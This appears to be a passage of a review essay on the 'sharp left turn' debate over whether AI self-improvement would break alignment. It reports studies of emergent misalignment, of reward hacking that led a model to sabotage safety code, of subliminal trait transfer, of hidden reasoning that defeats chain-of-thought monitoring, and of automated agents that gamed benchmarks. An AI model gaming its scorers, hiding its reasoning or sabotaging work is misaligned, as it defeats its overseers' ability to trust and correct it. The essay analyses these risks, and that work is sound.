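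Ev, the designer in Byrnes's analogy, stayed away the whole time, but Byrnes admits that developers can supervise an AI while it runs, and that this "really changes the mental image". He also accepts that a cleverer designer would have foreseen some of the surprises, though he expects at least some developers to be careless. He has less faith in testing before release, because an AI that keeps learning will meet situations that no test included. So the warning applies mainly to systems that can keep making discoveries faster than people can follow them.

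### Would Ev be disappointed?

Cannell thinks humans are a great success in evolutionary terms. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and the discussions around it, he points out that there are about 8 billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, a difference of more than four orders of magnitude. He measures success by the species, so it doesn't matter to him that many individuals have no children. He also doubts that people ever stopped caring about reproduction, and mentions the old nobility's obsession with bloodlines.

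In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace (2024) argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, not only genes. She suggests that humans may be doing "astonishingly well" by that standard because they have a chance of spreading across the galaxies, though they could also wipe themselves out.

Commenters objected that neither measure matches what selection does. Selection mostly favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours but lowers everyone's fertility a little will spread through the species, even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

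Another commenter thought human survival was weak evidence of alignment. Creatures with almost any long-term goal have reason to stay alive and gather resources, so we should expect humans to want to settle the galaxy whether or not they share natural selection's "goal". Human survival would be reassuring about AI only if what we wanted from an AI was something it would pursue anyway.

Byrnes thinks the question of whether Ev is satisfied has no answer. Suppose people one day replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that does the same job. Ev might be pleased if she wanted them to spread their genes in any chemical form, but it would be a catastrophe if she cared about DNA in particular. Either wish would have led her to create the same people 100,000 years ago, so we can't tell from their history which she had. For Byrnes, the important point is that Ev was surprised, and that AI developers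 might be too.

This is a weaker claim than Soares's. Cannell's figures are a reason to think that the surprise has been a pleasant one so far. The Ev story supports the view that developers cannot safely predict what a system will want after it has transformed its own situation, but it doesn't show that the system will usually want something terrible.

Byrnes and Kulveit both reject Pope's account, but they don't agree on a replacement. Byrnes writes in a footnote that Kulveit's post "just confused" him. Their accounts could be combined, since a second evolutionary search would need generation, selection and accumulation. But Kulveit thinks nobody understands the human jump well enough to draw lessons about AI from it, while Byrnes thinks he can identify what drove it. If Kulveit is right, Pope's first premise fails and the history gives no reason to revise the odds. If Byrnes is right,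 the premise can be met, but with a mechanism that developers might one day build into an AI.

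## Could AIs that improve their own training repeat the jump?

Mowshowitz thought the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope left open, AIs doing AI research and AIs making their own training data, closely resembled the process that Pope thinks caused the human jump. AIs that do AI research are like people working out how to train other people, and AIs that make training data are like adults preparing lessons for children.

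He also thought the speed alone would be alarming. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries, and the information age for decades. If AIs could do research as well as people, but faster and in many copies, he expected the next stage to take years and the one after it months, which he considered a sharp enough turn.

Pope replied that a fast takeoff becomes a sharp left turn only if alignment also breaks. A commenter added that the AI's inner learning would have to improve rapidly while gradient descent did not. If AI research improves gradient descent too, developers also get a better tool for shaping the system. Mowshowitz clarified that he meant the speed would be enough to break alignment. He did not think experiments on today's systems could rule this out, because treating them as a guide to far more general systems assumes the conclusion.

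### Pope's loop

Pope thinks autonomous learning, meaning lasting improvement without new training data from outside, requires a generator-discriminator gap. The system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. In his reply to Mowshowitz he described how such a system would improve:

1. Train a model on some data. Its outputs will then vary in quality about as much as the data did.
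2. Sample many outputs and score them with a classifier. This can be another model, a person, or a program that runs the output and checks the result.
3. Keep the outputs that score well and train a new model on them.
4. Repeat with the new model. If the classifier was built from the old model, build a better one from the new model.

The loop works as long as high scores indicate real quality. Pope expects that in most fields they will eventually stop doing so, and progress will then stall.

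Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are good, 89% are plainly bad, and 1% are bad but convincing. The classifier passes 90% of the good outputs, 10% of the plainly bad ones, and all of the bad but convincing ones. Each new model reproduces exactly the mixture that passed.

| Round | Good | Plainly bad | Bad but convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
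| 3 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% |

The first three rounds appear very successful. After that, the classifier has almost no plainly bad outputs left to remove. Bad outputs that look convincing become more common because they pass slightly more often than good ones, and the average score keeps rising while quality falls.

Chess avoids this problem because the rules always determine who won, and mathematics can avoid it with software that checks proofs. Pope points out that nobody has an equally reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies is better. He therefore expects self-improvement to go much further in some fields than in others.

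Mowshowitz accepts most of this, including where the loop fails, but he worries about what the system has become by then, while Pope emphasizes that progress stops. Mowshowitz argues that the loop produces a model that is very good at satisfying the classifier, including by exploiting its flaws, and that later rounds may amplify those flaws. He thinks the loop would be safe only if the classifier could withstand exploitation by the model at every step, which he expects only in rare fields such as chess.

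### Do language models keep what they work out?

Pope's comparison with culture depends on AI training already preserving what models learn. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Mowshowitz's post, thought this was false. A person who proves a theorem can show it to someone else, who can then use it without repeating the proof. When a language model proves a theorem, the result is lost when the conversation ends. Training the model on the proof makes it better at going through the proof's steps, but Ruthenis argued that it needs many examples before it can use the theorem freely.

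His evidence was the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". Several commenters replied that people have the same trouble. One had to practise flashcards in both directions, and guessed that about 20% of the knowledge carried over after memorizing the Greek letters one way. Another pointed out that models easily reverse a fact that is in their context, and fail only when they must recall it from training. A third noted that developers can make a model's deductions permanent by storing them for later retrieval or by training on them.

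The replies show that the reversal curse is weak evidence of a basic difference between people and language models, but not that models in 2023 were building on their own discoveries as a scientific community does. Byrnes made a more careful version of the complaint in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, published in January 2025. He granted that language models can often judge whether an idea is plausible, but said they had no good way to make that judgement last. People drop a belief when they see that it is wrong, and the next textbook leaves it out. A model could accumulate such corrections only within one conversation, or when its developers retrained it.

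### Is a long chain of thought the inner optimizer?

By then, developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train models to write long chains of thought before answering. A commenter asked whether very long chains on hard problems more or less met Pope's three conditions for repeating the human jump: a deliberately created inner optimizer, vastly more optimization by it than by the outer training process, and no supervision.

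The reply, from someone other than Pope, gave two differences. First, training can act on the reasoning itself, whereas evolution cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. Second, a model starts each chain of reasoning with whatever it has already learned about human values.

The gap is also smaller. If a model writes 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before one update to its weights, and we count every token as an inner step, the ratio is 100,000 to one, far below Pope's billions to one. Writing those tokens doesn't change the weights.

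The commenter who gave this reply still thought that optimizing the chain of thought was a bad idea. A model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else, and its developers would then lose a useful way of monitoring it. If they reward only the answers, as many safety researchers would prefer, Pope's third condition is closer to being met.

### Learning is not the same as AI research

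Byrnes thinks most talk of AIs improving AI misses the change he is worried about. If programmers' code corresponds to the human genome, AIs that write better training code are like early humans who bred more intelligent children. Humans never did this, but went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains and without new training data from outside.

He made this point to a commenter who expected gradual progress because scaling takes so much computing power. The commenter cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the twentieth power of the desired accuracy, so a 10% improvement would take nearly seven times as much (1.1²⁰). Byrnes answered that humans had improved enormously without any more computing power per brain.

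For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the start of open-ended autonomous learning, and in January 2025 he thought it had not begun. Good behaviour by existing models therefore could not show whether alignment would survive it. He would bet on the turn taking longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, although he expects people to waste that time. His version is slower than the one Soares described and depends less on AI research than the one Mowshowitz described.

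### Eight methods and eleven advances

Pope argued directly that alignment would survive AI-driven research. He listed eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles. He paired each with eleven recent capability advances, such as a better balance between model size and data, and arithmetic that uses fewer bits. He expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs.

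Pope did expect some capability advances to interfere with alignment methods. For instance, adding a system that looks up documents might upset the settings developers had chosen for training on human feedback. But he thought ordinary engineering could fix such problems, especially since the people behind the advances had not tried to keep them compatible with alignment methods. His main exception was work on models' internal structure, which may have to start again when the design changes. He urged researchers to pair advances with alignment methods at random and measure the interference.

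Mowshowitz read this as a general argument that alignment is easy. Pope objected that he was discussing only whether AI research by AIs would itself cause misalignment, and Mowshowitz apologized. He still wondered why Pope would say that the techniques "already generalize" if that was no evidence about the future. Mowshowitz himself thought that large enough advances in capability inherently break alignment under every known technique.

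A commenter replied that nearly all the evidence suggested the opposite, because more capable models had been easier to work with and the old techniques usually worked better on them. Another answered that this would stop being true if a model were scheming against its developers. They also thought the same technique could work less well on a stronger model, because that model may be better at exploiting flaws in whatever scores it.

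Most of the eleven advances on Pope's list make training cheaper, faster or more stable, and none lets a model keep learning by itself. If human researchers' improvements rarely disturb alignment, similar improvements by AIs probably won't either. But the list doesn't show what would happen after the different kind of advance that Mowshowitz and Byrnes expect to cause trouble.

### Small datasets with wide effects

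Pope was more worried about AIs refining their own training data, since he thought a model's values come mostly from data. He still considered the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also argued that because models learn from such varied text, no one part is likely to ruin their alignment. If one part could easily do so, current techniques would not work. He found the longer-term effects of training models on other models' outputs harder to predict.

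Two experiments from 2025 bear on these premises, though neither was a reply to Pope. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class.

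This is hard to reconcile with Pope's first premise unless "similar" has a very broad meaning. Insecure code and praise for enslaving humans have little in common except the kind of character who might produce both. The security-class version suggests that the model learned that character, since the code was the same and only the apparent intention differed. The result is less damaging to his second premise, which concerned small parts of a huge mixture, because Betley and colleagues trained an already trained model intensively on one kind of data. But an AI that refines its own data might well do the same.

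Later work suggested that the effect was easier to produce and to undo than it had first seemed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

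The follow-up closest to Pope's loop is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then rewarded it for passing tests in environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misalignment. So a loop that rewards high scores for bad work may make a model misaligned rather than just stall, although developers who notice have ways to limit the damage.

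The other experiment used training data that looked harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

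The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The transfer is therefore fragile and would have little effect on a new model trained from scratch. But a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs is both teacher and student, so it meets the main condition of a shared base model. Inspecting the data would not reveal which traits it was passing on. A well-aligned teacher's traits could presumably transfer the same way, so this is more a problem for checking data than a reason to expect values to get worse.

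### How fast is AI research now?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AIs can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Pope had predicted a sharp upward kink around when AIs contribute more than people do, and by these figures that point had not arrived.

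Outsiders cannot easily check this. The nonprofit METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI proofs can be relevant to judgement as well as speed, depending on how the AI finds them. By the time of Byrnes's review, developers were building systems such as AlphaProof, which search for proofs and use the proof checker Lean to verify them. Such a system fits Pope's loop, with Lean as a classifier that is never wrong.

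The results without such code suggest that AIs now have much of the mathematical discernment that Byrnes thought they lacked. But the results don't show that a group of AIs could build mathematics from nothing, as people did, because these models began with human mathematics and developers trained them.

### Can AIs do the alignment work?

If AIs speed up research, they might speed up alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and posting the results for the others to build on. The researchers hid one benchmark from the agents.

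The best methods improved the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas that 28 experienced researchers had submitted for seven of the problems. On deception, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues stress that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

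This was Pope's kind of loop with a carefully protected classifier, and it worked. It also had more of Byrnes's three ingredients than the models he described in 2025. The agents generated methods, benchmarks selected among them, and a shared forum and memory files preserved what the agents learned. But these lessons accumulated in notes and code, not in the agents' own weights, and each run had a fixed target. People had chosen the benchmarks, and the gains from optimizing only one did not generalize.

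Even here, some agents tried to game the scores. The monitors caught and excluded cheating, including attempts to secretly use benchmark data, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In a separate project, *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which an agent spent part of its time gaming the metric and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

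Much therefore depends on AIs' judgement where no benchmark exists, and some evidence shows it improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Some alignment work is much harder to check than that. Chen and colleagues chose to work on measurable failures partly because that work is safer to automate than tasks such as extracting information that a model has learned but doesn't output. In those tasks, they argue, human judgement is flawed and people could miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

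Pope's account predicts rapid progress where a good classifier exists and slow progress where it doesn't. This is less reassuring for alignment than he suggested. Much capability research has measurable goals, so AIs could speed it up well before anyone can trust them with the alignment problems that are hardest to measure.
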